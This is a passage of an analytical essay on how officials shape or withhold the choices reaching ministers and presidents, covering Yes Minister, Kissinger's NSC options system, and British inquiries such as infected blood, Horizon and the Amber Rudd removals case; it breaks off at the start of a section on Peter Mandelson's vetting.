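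Lynn was on the left. According to the political scientist Stephen Dyson in Good Authority, Lynn's targets were the pompous conservatives he had known at Cambridge. Jay wrote in 1980 that a total victory for either ministers or officials would be disastrous. But Sir Humphrey still measures a department's success by its staff and budget, as Niskanen's officials do, so the series can't count as independent support for Niskanen's theory. An article in Economic Affairs, *Yes Minister* (2006), recommends the series for teaching the logic of self-interested bureaucracy, but doesn't address whether real officials behave that way.

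### Sir Humphrey's methods and their originals

In the episode "Big Brother", Hacker wants safeguards for a national database, but his officials keep putting him off. His predecessor, now in opposition, explains the five stages by which officials stall a minister and reveals that a white paper already exists. Sir Humphrey has withheld the one document Hacker needed, and Hacker finds out only because someone outside the department knows about it. Crossman's diaries document earlier, real cases of suppressed reports.

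"The Compassionate Society" is about a new hospital with nearly 500 administrators and no doctors or nurses. Hacker proposes to replace 300 of the administrators with medical staff or close the hospital. Sir Humphrey arranges for a militant union leader to transfer there, so that either course will cause a strike. This makes Hacker's preferred options worse, much as an official might worsen a minister's reversion point. Lynn has pointed to a real hospital without patients, but it parallels only the episode's setting and isn't evidence that officials used Sir Humphrey's method.

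In "The Key", Sir Humphrey moves Hacker's political adviser, Dorothy Wainwright, to a room far from the prime minister's. Bowie (2026), in *Yes Minister creator*, asked Lynn for the most surprising tactic his research had uncovered. Lynn chose this one and explained that "influence diminishes with distance". An adviser that far away overhears less and sees fewer papers, so the prime minister has nobody nearby to tell him what is missing.

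"The Ministerial Broadcast" shows how officials can use framing to get the survey result they want. Sir Humphrey shows Woolley that a pollster can get him to support national service by first asking about teenage crime and discipline, and then to oppose it by asking about war and guns. The polling company Ipsos tried this in February 2024 with 2,158 adults, showing each set of questions to half of them. Ipsos' *Yes Prime Minister, questionnaire design matters* reports that the two halves gave different answers. According to a post in the forum thread *Yes, Prime Minister*, which is a weak source, people favoured national service by 45% to 38% after the first set and opposed it by 48% to 34% after the second. On those figures, support fell by only 11 points, so the questions could tip a close result, but most people probably kept their opinion. Ipsos adds that British Polling Council rules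 require companies to publish all the relevant questions in order, so a suspicious minister could find the trick.

Officials in the series also repeatedly hide papers under piles of other papers, and in the 2013 revival they put them at the bottom of the prime minister's red box. In real life, Crossman's private secretary, George Moseley, advised him on how to move letters from one tray to the other unread. Officials then dealt with the letters, as they would have if they had hidden them, but Crossman had agreed to it.

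When Sir Humphrey calls a proposal "courageous", he means that it will lose Hacker the election, and Hacker usually drops it. This may be honest advice in a flattering form. Crossman recorded clearer cases of steering, in which officials said that an organisation objected when they knew it didn't. Sir Humphrey's control of what a meeting decided is also based on the altered minutes that Crossman described.

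### What ministers, officials and academics said

Margaret Thatcher praised the "closely observed portrayal of what goes on in the corridors of power". Penguin's *Jonathan Lynn* quotes this as praise for *The Complete Yes Minister*, which retells the series as Hacker's diaries. In January 1984 she performed a sketch with the two main actors in which she ordered Hacker and Sir Humphrey to get rid of the government's economists. Bell, in an article for the Royal Television Society, says her press officer apparently wrote most of the sketch.

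William Hague, a former Conservative leader and Welsh secretary, presented two programmes on Radio 4 in 2005 about how true to life *Yes Minister* had been. *Authentic brilliance* (Vestey, 2005) reviewed the first, in which Robin Butler, Thatcher's former cabinet secretary, said that it had been hard to hold meetings on broadcast nights because everyone wanted to watch. He recalled Thatcher telling him in arguments, "This is like something out of Yes, Minister!" Butler thought the series one of the best textbooks on British government, but denied that officials "habitually" behaved like Sir Humphrey. Vestey took this to mean that they did so much of the time, though Butler may have meant only that they sometimes did. Kenneth Clarke, a cabinet minister under Thatcher, thought the authenticity came from the language, which was the polite "mandarin" of the more old-fashioned officials. His remark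 doesn't settle how officials treated ministers.

David Cameron said in January 2013 that there were "elements of truth" in the programme's portrayal of government, according to BBC's *Does Whitehall still say Yes, Prime Minister?* The Conservative MP Douglas Carswell challenged him in Parliament because Cameron had earlier denied any Sir Humphrey factor in government. BBC's *PMQs* reports that the only answer Carswell got was advice to find a sense of humour.

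Gus O'Donnell, cabinet secretary from 2005 to 2011, used the series to show how much had changed. In *Former Cabinet Secretary Lord O'Donnell Interview with Lord Hennessy* (2013), he recalled a scene in which a specialist tells Hacker that his own career won't go far because he is an economist. O'Donnell was also an economist and had reached the top. Although the series is about officials obeying ministers too little, he was worried about too much obedience. He said that officials who told ministers "Yes Minister" all the time would have failed them, because their job is to warn.

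The academic Colin Talbot gave the strongest endorsement, calling the series "terrifyingly accurate" in *Central intelligence* (2005). He thought its picture of officials resisting reform was probably even truer by then. His main example was Michael Heseltine's attempt in the mid-1990s to break up the civil service. Talbot wrote that Butler had been confident that he and his colleagues had thwarted it, and the two white papers that followed were titled *Continuity and Change*. Talbot also observed that most outsiders brought into the centre of government as advisers or "czars" had left unhappily. His examples show officials successfully protecting their own organisation, but he doesn't say whether they did it by keeping facts from Heseltine or by arguing with him.

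Lynn himself has become more sympathetic to officials. He told Bowie that they are "extremely clever people who run the country" and that Sir Humphrey "has a point" in distrusting politicians who will do anything for votes. He also said he hoped institutional resistance had not lessened.

### Open conflict and a united civil service

According to the BBC's 2013 analysis, officials sometimes clash with ministers, but rarely as openly as on screen, and ministers complain more about officials' incompetence than about their opposition to policy. The analysis also described the official's art as changing a minister's mind without the minister noticing. If that is right, the series exaggerates the drama but not necessarily the officials' influence, because a comedy has to show its audience the manoeuvres that a successful official would hide.

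Former ministers' accounts are mostly less dramatic than the series. The Irish Times' *Ministers reveal the mysteries of the cabinet merry-go-round* reports that more than 70 of them, interviewed by the Institute for Government, were mostly warm about their officials. Civil Service World's *There were not many 'Yes, Minister' experiences* takes its title from the words of Richard Caborn, a Labour minister. In the larger set of interviews that McAlary and Bryer used, ministers complained mainly of slowness and caution. Francis Maude, a Cabinet Office minister from 2010 to 2015, once said in public that government procurement was badly run. When a retired permanent secretary replied that officials had known this for ages, Maude wanted to know why nobody had done anything about it. The officials may simply have got used to the waste, rather than tolerating it for a reason as Sir Humphrey would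 have.

The series also makes officials seem more united than they are. Sir Humphrey's fellow permanent secretaries nearly always share his aims, whereas Greenway watched officials fight for months over the wording of a submission. In an interview covered in *A 3am A&E trip and 'Yes, Minister' moments* (Owen, 2023), Sir Brandon Lewis, a former Home Office minister, said that officials there worked in separate groups and sent papers to him and the home secretary at the same time. As a result, he and the home secretary were already arguing by the time he learned that they disagreed. Lewis put this down to a habit of sending everything to the home secretary, though a scheming permanent secretary might have arranged it to divide them. He persuaded two home secretaries in turn to stop the practice.

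### A portrait of the 1970s?

The writers recorded the first episode on 4 February 1979, three months before Thatcher came to power, according to the British Comedy Guide. Crossman, Castle, Williams and Donoughue all described Labour governments of the 1960s and 1970s. By the time the series ended in 1988, Thatcher had been prime minister for nearly nine years, and the government was starting to move much of the civil service's work into separate agencies. In Dunleavy's account, senior officials barely resisted that change, which is hard to reconcile with Sir Humphrey, who fights for every post.

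Inglis (2015), reviewing Graham McCann's history of the series in *A Very Courageous Decision*, puts the change about halfway through both the run and Thatcher's time in office. He argues that officials and ministers then learned to speak in corporate clichés and to deny the truth. Clarke's remark about old-fashioned language supports the claim about clichés. But officials can change their vocabulary without changing what they tell ministers, and Inglis's short review offers no evidence on whether that changed too.

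Jay attributed the series' long life to the BBC's low pay. He and Lynn had to fit the writing around other work, months before broadcast, so they couldn't use topical jokes and wrote about permanent things instead. Kenneth Clarke helped the writers bring the later episodes up to date. In 2015, net.wars informally polled a handful of officials and found that they still thought it efficient to get things past a minister unnoticed. That practice doesn't depend on how officials talked in 1975.

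### Did ministers start to fear Sir Humphrey?

Donoughue joined Tony Blair's government after 1997 with colleagues who had grown up with the series. He told Dyson that some of them set out "to demonstrate their masculinity by not listening to their civil servants". He remembered them saying, "I'm not going to let Sir Humphrey run me!", although they had no idea what to do instead. Lynn told Bowie that the caricature can make new ministers too suspicious of their staff, which is unlikely to be good for government.

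This is weak evidence that the series affected politics, because both men helped to create it and neither could say how those ministers would have behaved without it. Crossman and Benn distrusted their officials years before the series began. McAlary and Bryer describe relations as rocky since 2010, and say that Brexit and the pandemic made them worse. *Reading political comedy* (2010), a study of viewers' responses, found that viewers often judged the series by its authenticity and thought it a realistic account of a minister's work. Young viewers who later became ministers may well have thought the same, but nobody seems to have compared ministers' trust in officials before and after 1980. The series could also have helped some ministers, since those who have seen the red-box trick may read all the papers in the box.

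### Why recognition proves little

Lewis told the Institute that on his first day as a minister in 2012, an official gave him a guidance note to sign which explained that there was no government guidance on the subject. When Lewis pointed this out, the official said, "Yes minister." Lewis still didn't know whether the man was joking. He remembered the note because it was absurd, but a minister who sees 30 submissions a day for 200 days handles 6,000 in a year. Insiders who recognise a scene are saying that something like it happened at least once, but it could happen every week or once in a career.

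Much of the praise also played along with the joke. Lord Allen of Abbeydale, a former permanent secretary at the Home Office, reviewed the book of Hacker's diaries as though Hacker were a real minister, and found it more illuminating than the diaries of other cabinet ministers. He was being funny, so his review should not be treated as evidence of accuracy. After 1980, ministers also had a ready phrase for any bad experience with officials. Baroness Warsi, a Foreign Office minister from 2012 to 2014, said that her officials answered "Yes, minister, no, minister, three bags full, minister" and then kept their own priorities. The phrase makes the foot-dragging she described sound like one of Sir Humphrey's plots.

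Those who vouched for the series often had something to gain or had contributed to it. Thatcher wanted to cut the civil service, and Donoughue and Clarke, who discussed the series on Hague's programme, had helped to inform it. Jay noticed that officials and politicians each thought it was right about the other group but not about their own.

Even accounts linking the programme to real events can be unreliable. Jay said that a scene in which officials crowd into Hacker's sleeping compartment on a train came from research, but Lynn told Bowie that he took it from a Marx Brothers film and only later heard that the same thing had happened to Wilson. In the story Lynn heard, Wilson was travelling to a party conference in Blackpool on the night Rhodesia declared independence. But Rhodesia did so in November 1965, about six weeks after Labour's Blackpool conference ended. Butler remembered watching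 an episode called "The Arms Inquiry" while secretaries typed the government's response to a real inquiry into arms sales to Iraq. No episode has that title, and he was probably watching "The Whisky Priest".

Jay wrote that even if a minister and his permanent secretary had let him sit in on their meetings, he couldn't have known whether they behaved the same way when he wasn't there. He called this "the light in the refrigerator problem". Papers that officials wrote only for one another are less open to that objection.

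## Government archives: the options papers of the Nixon White House

In the weeks before Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, American officials argued in unusually frank memoranda about who should control the choices that reached him. Henry Kissinger, a Harvard professor whom Nixon had picked as his national security adviser, wanted that control for the White House, and the State Department, which runs American diplomacy, wanted to keep it. The government later declassified the memoranda and published them in *Organization and Management of U.S. Foreign Policy, 1969–1972*. Daalder and Destler (1999), in *The Nixon Administration National Security Council*, published a discussion they had led among ten people who had worked in Nixon's system or dealt with it from elsewhere. The memoranda record what the designers wanted before anyone knew how the system would turn out. The ten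 participants knew what had happened next, but they were speaking thirty years later and most had worked for Kissinger.

### One real choice

The National Security Council, or NSC, is the committee in which the president discusses foreign and military policy with the vice-president, the secretaries of state and defense and a few others. Nixon's predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, seldom used it to make decisions. He settled major questions with a handful of advisers at a Tuesday lunch with no formal agenda. In a memorandum of 27 December 1968, Kissinger told Nixon that the advisers often knew too little about the subject, and that nobody made sure they had considered all the relevant alternatives. Colonel Robert Pursley, an aide to the secretary of defense, saw that his boss sometimes learned the topics three or four hours before lunch, and often had no time to read anything or consult his staff.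 Johnson gave his decisions orally, and Pursley thought this made it easy, or convenient, for people to forget them.

Departments could also narrow the president's choice in the papers they wrote, so better preparation would not have been enough. Kissinger warned against the use of decoy options, "the all-too-frequent practice of setting up extreme alternatives as straw men" beside the course officials favoured. Suppose a president asks how to help an ally fighting rebels, and the paper offers withdrawal, invasion or more military aid. He will choose the aid, and may not notice that nobody has asked him how much to send or what to demand in return.

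Kissinger also wanted to prevent any "compromise or consensus which hides alternatives". If diplomats and generals disagree about whether aid will work, they can agree on a vague sentence before the paper reaches the president, who will never learn that they disagreed. In January, Kissinger told Nixon that the Foreign Service, the State Department's career diplomats, was best at compromising differences and avoiding open disagreement. If a president received an agreed recommendation with a decoy option on either side, he had only one real choice.

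Kissinger stood to gain from describing the departments this way, since he was proposing to take over part of their work. But Elliot Richardson, who was about to become the State Department's second-in-command, rewrote much of Kissinger's plan and left the warning about straw men unchanged.

### A system for producing options

Roger Morris, who served on the NSC staff, later credited Morton Halperin with drafting the plan. Halperin had taught at Harvard with Kissinger and then worked in the Pentagon, and he studied how government departments compete for influence. In his account, as Daalder summarised it, he and Lawrence Eagleburger, a diplomat, wanted to give the president control of foreign policy and a real choice of options. They drew on papers by General Andrew Goodpaster, who had been an aide to President Eisenhower. Under the new system, a decision was supposed to go through five steps:

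1. The White House issued a National Security Study Memorandum, or NSSM, which told departments what question to study.
2. A group of officials from several departments, usually under an assistant secretary of state, wrote a paper on the alternatives, with the costs and consequences of each.
3. A Review Group under Kissinger checked that the question deserved the president's attention, that the paper contained all the realistic alternatives, and that it gave the facts and each department's views fairly.
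4. The NSC discussed the paper without voting. Nixon told its first meeting that he would listen to every point of view, think about it in private and then decide.
5. A National Security Decision Memorandum told the departments what he had decided.

The Review Group was the main defence against decoy options and hidden compromises. Its members came from the same departments that had written the papers, but their job was to define the choice rather than agree on an answer. At the first NSC meeting, Kissinger said the president wanted alternatives, "not a single answer waffle", and Nixon added that he wanted minority views clearly stated.

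This gave Kissinger a good deal of control over the agenda. He would draw up the NSC's agenda in consultation with the secretaries of state and defense, and his staff would combine the departments' papers and sharpen the options. The staff could also study a controversial subject alone, so that departments would not become alarmed before Nixon had decided which options to take seriously. For Vietnam and nuclear forces, the plan reversed the usual order. Kissinger's staff would write the first list of options before the inauguration, and the departments would then check it for mistakes and omissions.

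### The State Department objects

Alexis Johnson, the ambassador to Japan, was about to take a senior post at the State Department when he met Kissinger in a New York hotel on 5 January 1969. The meeting lasted about 15 minutes, and Johnson had two minutes to object. When he got back to Tokyo, he sent Richardson a long message urging him to "mount the ramparts".

The diplomats were defending a system that Johnson had helped create in 1966. The State Department chaired the interdepartmental committees, which could decide any question within their remit unless a member insisted on taking it higher. The president might therefore hear nothing about a question on which the departments agreed. The State Department argued that it had the experienced staff, that ambassadors already reported to it, and that the Foreign Service was in a real sense the president's own staff. Kissinger replied that diplomats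 still had their department's interests even if they called themselves the president's men. His paper concluded, "If the President wants to control policy, he must control the policy making machinery."

Richardson's version of the plan had no Review Group. The secretary of state and Kissinger would settle the agenda together, and the NSC staff would still check papers for missing alternatives. Both sides thus accepted that someone outside the group that wrote a paper should check it for omissions. They disagreed about whether the secretary of state should have an equal say in what happened next.

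Melvin Laird, the incoming secretary of defense, warned Kissinger that the plan would create a "closed loop", in which all intelligence passed through Kissinger and his staff, who could then isolate the president and his cabinet from the people who had produced it. Kissinger later dismissed most of this as a smokescreen, and said that Laird wanted only the right to propose studies and a place for the CIA director at NSC meetings. But the day before Laird wrote, Kissinger's military assistant, Alexander Haig, had advised that information should reach the president through Kissinger wherever possible. Haig reasoned that "information is power", so he expected departments to hold intelligence back to strengthen their own secretaries.

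On 13 January, Nixon rejected Richardson's changes, except for some that Kissinger had already accepted, and called this his "firm and definite decision". He had considered Richardson's paper, but Kissinger had also sent him a summary of the State Department's case with a rebuttal attached. The final orders let other NSC members propose agenda items, gave department heads the interdepartmental papers at the same time as the Review Group, and named the secretary of state as the president's principal foreign policy adviser. Daniel Davidson, who joined Kissinger's staff, remembered him saying that Nixon, unlike many presidents, had decided not to give the State Department one last chance.

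### What the first Vietnam study revealed

On 21 January, the day after the inauguration, the White House issued NSSM 1, the study memorandum on Vietnam. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND Corporation analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, had helped to write it. NSSM 1 put 28 questions about the war to the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA, the military command in Vietnam and others, and asked for separate answers so that they could not agree on a common answer first. The CIA and the military had done that in 1967, when the CIA dropped its higher count of enemy forces and agreed to an estimate that the military would accept.

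The separate answers fell into two camps. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, and the commanders in Vietnam were fairly hopeful. The CIA and the Pentagon's civilian analysts were much gloomier. The military's figures implied that it would take 8.3 years, at the current rate, to bring the rest of South Vietnam's population under the government's control, while the Pentagon civilians' figures implied 13.4 years. An agreed paper might have said that progress was steady but slow, which both sides could have signed.

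Yet both camps thought South Vietnam's army could not hold off the Viet Cong and a large North Vietnamese force without American combat support. Nixon could give this conclusion more weight than an ordinary joint statement, because hopeful and gloomy officials had reached it separately. The gloomier camp could also be wrong. The CIA, for example, doubted the military's claim that the enemy was bringing large quantities of supplies through a Cambodian port, but documents captured in 1970 showed the military had been closer to the truth. Nixon could not have known this in 1969, but he could see that the question was open.

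The study's effect on policy is harder to judge. Winston Lord, who worked for Halperin, told Daalder and Destler that it had helped shape the administration's approach, especially the policy of handing the fighting to South Vietnamese forces. He acknowledged that Nixon and Kissinger may already have had some views of their own.

### A good first year

Halperin judged that the system worked well for nine to twelve months and then fell apart. Daalder summarised this judgement at the 1998 discussion, which Halperin missed, from an unpublished paper Halperin had written in 1974. Halperin left the staff in September 1969, so the period he praised was about as long as his own time running the system. He may have been flattering himself, but the record of meetings partly supports him. A list in *Organization and Management of U.S. Foreign Policy, 1969–1972* shows that the NSC met 36 times in 1969,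 21 in 1970, 11 in 1971 and three in 1972. Kissinger's Review Group and its successor met at least 140 times over the same four years. Departments went on preparing options but had fewer and fewer chances to argue about them in front of the president.

The 1969 review of chemical and biological weapons was probably the system's best work. Laird had asked for it because the Defense and State Departments disagreed. Halperin gave the job to Michael Guhin, who had just arrived from graduate school, because nobody else wanted it. The departments produced a 137-page paper with seven issues for decision and several options for each. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs opposed the change of policy in front of Nixon at the NSC meeting. Nixon renounced biological weapons that November.

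Pentagon officials then tried to keep toxins, the poisons that living things produce, by arguing that the decision did not cover those made artificially. They forced a second study of the question and lost again a few months later. Guhin thought nobody had felt shut out, though he had drafted the decision paper and was hardly a neutral judge. The Joint Chiefs' open dissent and the second study also suggest that officials who disagreed could get a hearing.

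The studies also gave the White House ideas it would not have had on its own. Nixon's first signal to China that he was open to better relations was to lift an American ban on importing Chinese pig bristles, used in shaving brushes. A study of China policy had mentioned the ban, and Helmut Sonnenfeldt, Kissinger's specialist on the Soviet Union, recalled that Kissinger had never heard of it.

### Decoys return

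The rule against decoys was less successful. Sonnenfeldt said that Kissinger's staff still expected the State Department to send "two extreme options and a middle option which was their preferred option". On 6 March 1969, less than seven weeks after the inauguration, Kissinger told the Review Group that Nixon liked having options but wanted it to remove the "obviously absurd" ones and mark which of the others were more logical or "respectable". This was a reasonable request from a busy president, but it let the Review Group, under Kissinger, influence his choice before he had read the arguments. The group could also remove a serious option by judging it absurd.

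Kissinger learned to use other people's options in much the same way. Philip Odeen, who handled defence questions on his staff from 1971, said Kissinger always managed to have agencies supporting a wide range of positions. On arms control, the Joint Chiefs stood on the right and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency on the left, so his own proposal looked like a sensible compromise. Odeen's staff pushed for a wide range partly for that reason. The agencies sincerely wanted these options, so they were not strictly decoys, but they could make Kissinger's option look better just as decoys would. After the 1972 election, the White House replaced the arms control agency's leaders with people who stood to the right of the Joint Chiefs. Kissinger's staff then found themselves on the left, with nobody further left to make them look moderate.

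Kissinger also knew more than the people he was arguing with, and Odeen called it "a totally unfair fight". Odeen sent him a one-page summary, ten or twelve pages of detail and a thick analysis, and Kissinger read all three. The State Department's representative might have had a three-minute briefing in the car. Kissinger's staff also told him in advance what position each agency would take.

After the meeting, Kissinger usually explained the choice to Nixon. Lord recalled that NSC staff put their own views on top of the departments' papers, and Kissinger then added his. Unlike Johnson's adviser, Kissinger rarely took his experts to see the president. Odeen's only business visit to the Oval Office was on his last day, when he collected a pair of presidential cufflinks. If Kissinger had summarised a department's argument unfairly, Nixon would have had to find the mistake in the papers or hear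 about it from a cabinet secretary.

Laird and William Rogers, the secretary of state, once avoided this process by sending Nixon a joint memorandum. Lord remembered that Kissinger was furious and said they were putting the president in an impossible position. The joint recommendation was the kind of agreed advice Kissinger had criticised in 1968, and it left him no disagreement between the two departments to mediate.

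### China and the arms talks

Nixon and Kissinger made many of their most important decisions outside the system. Lord said that Vietnam, the Soviet Union and China were the subjects they kept most to themselves. He thought the White House ordered so many studies in 1969 partly for the analysis and partly to keep the departments too busy to interfere. Sonnenfeldt agreed that officials with less to do might have "smelled a rat".

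Kissinger's first visit to China, in July 1971, was so secret that Lord had to keep three sets of briefing books on the small plane to Asia. One was for those going to China, one for those who knew about the visit but would stay in Pakistan, and one for those who didn't know about it. When Kissinger wanted a change, Lord had to redo all three.

The following February, Nixon went to China himself. Kissinger and two aides negotiated the part of the joint statement, the Shanghai Communiqué, that dealt with Taiwan, while State Department officials discussed trade and cultural exchanges separately. Rogers and Marshall Green, his senior official for East Asia, saw the text only after China's leaders had approved it. Green objected to a sentence implying that all Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait believed there was one China, because some did not. The Chinese negotiator said the statement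 would collapse without the word "all", and Kissinger gave way. The State Department got only a few small changes. Rogers was in much the same position as a minister who receives a submission the night before an announcement, because rejecting the text would now mean a failed summit.

Kissinger handled nuclear arms talks the same way. An official American delegation had been negotiating limits with the Soviet Union, but the talks were stuck until he reached a deal through a private channel in May 1971. Sonnenfeldt said that the delegation and Rogers saw the agreement three minutes before the public announcement. Some of the delegation's formal instructions had served only to leave room for the secret talks.

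The secrecy caused problems for Kissinger too. American intelligence officers had dealt with several of China's senior officials during the Second World War, and the CIA still had the reports. Richard Solomon, an Asia specialist on the staff, said that nobody looked at them because so few people were allowed to know why they mattered. Two of Kissinger's aides warned him that the State Department had stopped sharing information. In December 1971 the White House discovered that the Joint Chiefs had been illicitly getting copies of NSC documents.

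Lord still doubted that the State Department would have got a better deal from China. He thought that Kissinger should have sworn a few of its experts to secrecy, and that somebody should have told Japan's prime minister beforehand. He also remembered the argument against including the experts, that a leak might have let opponents in Congress stop the whole thing.

### Whose policy was it?

Nixon's system broke the departments' control over which options reached the president, but much of that control passed to Kissinger. If Kissinger had been pursuing his own foreign policy, Nixon would only have replaced several advisers who could steer him with one who could do it more easily. The evidence suggests, however, that on the largest questions Kissinger was mostly carrying out what Nixon wanted.

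Goodpaster, who knew Nixon before Kissinger did, rejected the idea that the new president wanted only to control foreign policy. "He was going to do foreign policy," Goodpaster said. He once listened for 20 to 30 minutes while Nixon set out a plan for the Middle East, with a response to each move the other side might make. On 1 February 1969, less than two weeks after taking office, Nixon asked Kissinger how to establish relations with China. Nixon also wanted to keep Rogers, an old friend, out of important decisions, and Sonnenfeldt thought this came as a complete surprise to Kissinger. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the published documents describes the president's personal control of foreign policy as a main concern of both Nixon and Kissinger.

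Keeping the State Department out of the China talks therefore did not steer Nixon, who knew about it and wanted it. In the terms of the formal models, he kept formal authority, and Kissinger gained much of the real authority that the departments lost. Kissinger may have steered him on lesser questions. Odeen's account of the arms control options shows that Kissinger could make his own proposal look moderate and habitually did so. But none of the participants described a decision that Nixon would have made differently if he had known what Kissinger knew, and Nixon may often have wanted the moderate option anyway.

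Solomon distinguished between a president who asks his staff what to do and one who tells them what he wants and asks for help. Nixon was the second kind. A president who took office with fewer ideas about foreign policy would have depended much more on Kissinger's judgement of which options were respectable. Wilfrid Kohl, another former staff member, thought the NSC worked best as a contest between rival advocates when a subject was new or technical. On politically charged questions, a president who wanted early control would use the NSC quite differently.

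### What the military said was possible

Kissinger had much less success with the Pentagon. Odeen thought Kissinger lacked the background to challenge Laird on defence as readily as he challenged Rogers on diplomacy. Laird also found a way to influence decisions two years before Nixon took them. He wanted to leave Vietnam faster than Kissinger did, so each year he planned the budget on the assumption that American aircraft would soon be flying half as many bombing missions. When the White House later wanted more bombing, Nixon could still order it, but the services had to pay for it by giving up new ships, tanks or aircraft. The Joint Chiefs, who might otherwise have favoured the bombing, therefore sided with Laird.

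Military advisers can also remove an option by telling a president that it won't work. The best-known example comes from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when President Kennedy was considering an air strike on Soviet missiles in Cuba. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison argued that the Air Force had mistakenly ruled out the option Kennedy wanted, a small strike on the missiles alone. It instead offered a huge attack that included many other targets, and said that even this might not destroy every missile. According to Allison, the planners had relied on a manual that classed the missiles as mobile, and civilian experts found the following week that a limited strike would probably have succeeded. By then Kennedy had chosen a naval blockade.

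Kennedy had secretly recorded many of the meetings, and historians who have worked from the tapes since the 1990s have generally found the military's advice more open and more defensible than this. The Joint Chiefs did want a larger attack, but they explained to Kennedy that a strike on the missiles alone would leave Soviet aircraft in Cuba free to hit back. General Maxwell Taylor, their chairman, warned on the first day that no strike would be certain to destroy everything. His warning was sound, because American reconnaissance had not found all the missiles. Kennedy had other reasons to prefer a blockade, including the fear that the Soviet Union would retaliate against West Berlin. On 21 October he questioned the general who would have commanded the attack and learned that it would destroy at best about 90% of the missiles the Americans had located.

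## Public inquiries: what ministers were not told

A public inquiry can obtain a government's papers much sooner than a historian can, and question the people who wrote them. In Britain, an inquiry set up under the Inquiries Act 2005 can compel departments to produce documents and witnesses to give evidence, so it can compare what officials knew with what reached the minister. The inquiries into infected blood and the Post Office's Horizon computer system had these powers. Neither Sir Alex Allan, who reviewed how officials briefed the home secretary Amber Rudd in 2018, nor the MPs who examined Peter Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to Washington had them, although a vote in the House of Commons obliged the government to publish many of the papers about the appointment.

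### Infected blood: a line nobody checked

From the 1970s to the early 1990s, the NHS gave contaminated transfusions and blood products to tens of thousands of patients. About 1,250 people with bleeding disorders caught HIV, according to the Infected Blood Inquiry's *Volume 1*. When patients and their families asked the government to accept responsibility, ministers replied that the patients had received the best treatment available in the light of medical knowledge at the time.

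This was a "line to take", wording that officials write for ministers to use in public. The Law Gazette reports that officials used it in hundreds of submissions between 1985 and 2017, and made it central to their advice when infected patients sued. Fourteen health secretaries held office in those years, and each received the line from officials who had often inherited it from their own predecessors.

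The inquiry, which reported in May 2024, found that the line did not rest on "a solid foundation of evidence". Officials had felt that they were defending people who worked in the health service and government, and they preferred to believe the line. Evidence against it had existed from the start. By mid-1982 it was apparent that blood might transmit whatever caused AIDS, according to the summary in Planet Radio's *'Catalogue of failures, calamity, cover-up'*, but the government did nothing to reduce the risk. An official drafting a submission in 2005 would have had to search twenty-year-old files to discover this. The previous submission, which already contained the line, was probably much easier to find.

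Stanley (2024), a former civil servant, lists the officials' mistaken belief in the treatment among the main influences on their thinking. The officials also had a reason not to test that belief, because they feared that paying people with hepatitis C would be a step towards compensating patients for any medical accident, regardless of fault.

The inquiry concluded that somebody had deliberately destroyed one set of committee records, though BTW Media notes that it also found that other records were lost in ordinary ways and that no small group had directed a single plot. Sir Brian Langstaff, the inquiry's chair, said that people had hidden much of the truth "to save face and to save expense". Destroying a file can mislead ministers long afterwards, because later officials may sincerely tell them there is no evidence of a mistake.

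An official deliberately withholds a fact when they know it, expect it to matter to the minister and keep it back. A department can also mislead ministers through institutional habit, even fourteen in a row, while nearly every official who drafts a submission believes it is true. That is honest error rather than steering, although the department's files may have contained enough information to change the decision.

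### Horizon: assurances from a company

Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, falsely showed losses at Post Office branches. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most of its branches. The government owned the Post Office but let it operate as a company at arm's length, so information usually passed from its managers to officials in the business department, and then to a minister. Those officials often knew little more than the minister did.

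For years the Post Office assured ministers that Horizon, its accounting system, was reliable. Ed Davey, the minister responsible from 2010 to 2012, later accused it of lying to him and said that his officials had passed on its assurances. The Post Office had good reason to doubt those assurances by July 2013, when one of its lawyers, Simon Clarke, warned that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence in prosecutions had failed to disclose faults he knew about.

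Baroness Neville-Rolfe, a later minister, was suspicious enough in 2015 to ask the Post Office's new chairman, Tim Parker, to look into the matter. Parker commissioned a review by a senior barrister, Jonathan Swift, who recommended further work on several questions, including whether Fujitsu could alter branch accounts remotely. Parker wrote to Neville-Rolfe about the review but did not give her the full report. He told the inquiry that he had followed the company's legal advice to keep it confidential because of the risk of litigation.

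The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry gathered a great deal of evidence about what ministers heard. It lists 226 days of hearings and 298 witnesses who gave evidence in person (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025). The first volume of its final report, published in July 2025, covers the human impact and compensation. Westminster Brief's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry* records a minister telling the Commons that the second would deal with the causes. In July 2026 the inquiry was still announcing only the first volume, and Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* said the rest was highly unlikely to reach Parliament before September. Ministers gave their accounts under oath, but the published volume doesn't settle whether officials should have challenged the company.

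### Amber Rudd and the removal targets

In April 2018 Rudd was under pressure over the Windrush scandal, in which the Home Office had treated long-settled residents from the Caribbean as illegal immigrants. When a Commons committee asked her about targets for removing people from the country, she said the department had none. The next day she acknowledged in the Commons that Immigration Enforcement, the part of the Home Office that carried out removals, had used local targets to manage its own performance.

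The Guardian then published a June 2017 memo that referred to a target of 12,800 enforced removals. Officials had copied it to Rudd's office, but she said she had not seen it. Two days later the newspaper published a letter from Rudd to the prime minister that set out an aim of increasing enforced removals by more than 10%. She resigned that evening, saying she had inadvertently misled the committee.

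Allan, the prime minister's adviser on ministers' conduct, concluded that officials had not supported Rudd as they should have. He criticised them for briefing her poorly, not for deceiving her. Nobody in the Home Office stood to gain from letting the home secretary give a wrong answer that a leaked memo could expose within days. She also was not choosing a policy when she gave it, so officials had no decision to steer.

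The case shows that a paper's arrival in a minister's office is weak evidence that she knew what it said. An inquiry that found the June memo in Rudd's files might have concluded that she knew about the target. But a minister who receives dozens of papers a day can miss a fact in one of them, and she can forget a figure in a letter she signed fifteen months earlier.

### The vetting of Peter Mandelson

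In November 2024 the cabinet secretary, Simon Case, advised Keir Starmer, then prime minister, that the safest way to appoint a politician as ambassador to the United States was to obtain security clearance before announcing the name. Starmer announced on 20 December that he had chosen Peter Mandelson, a former Labour cabinet minister, and vetting began three days later.

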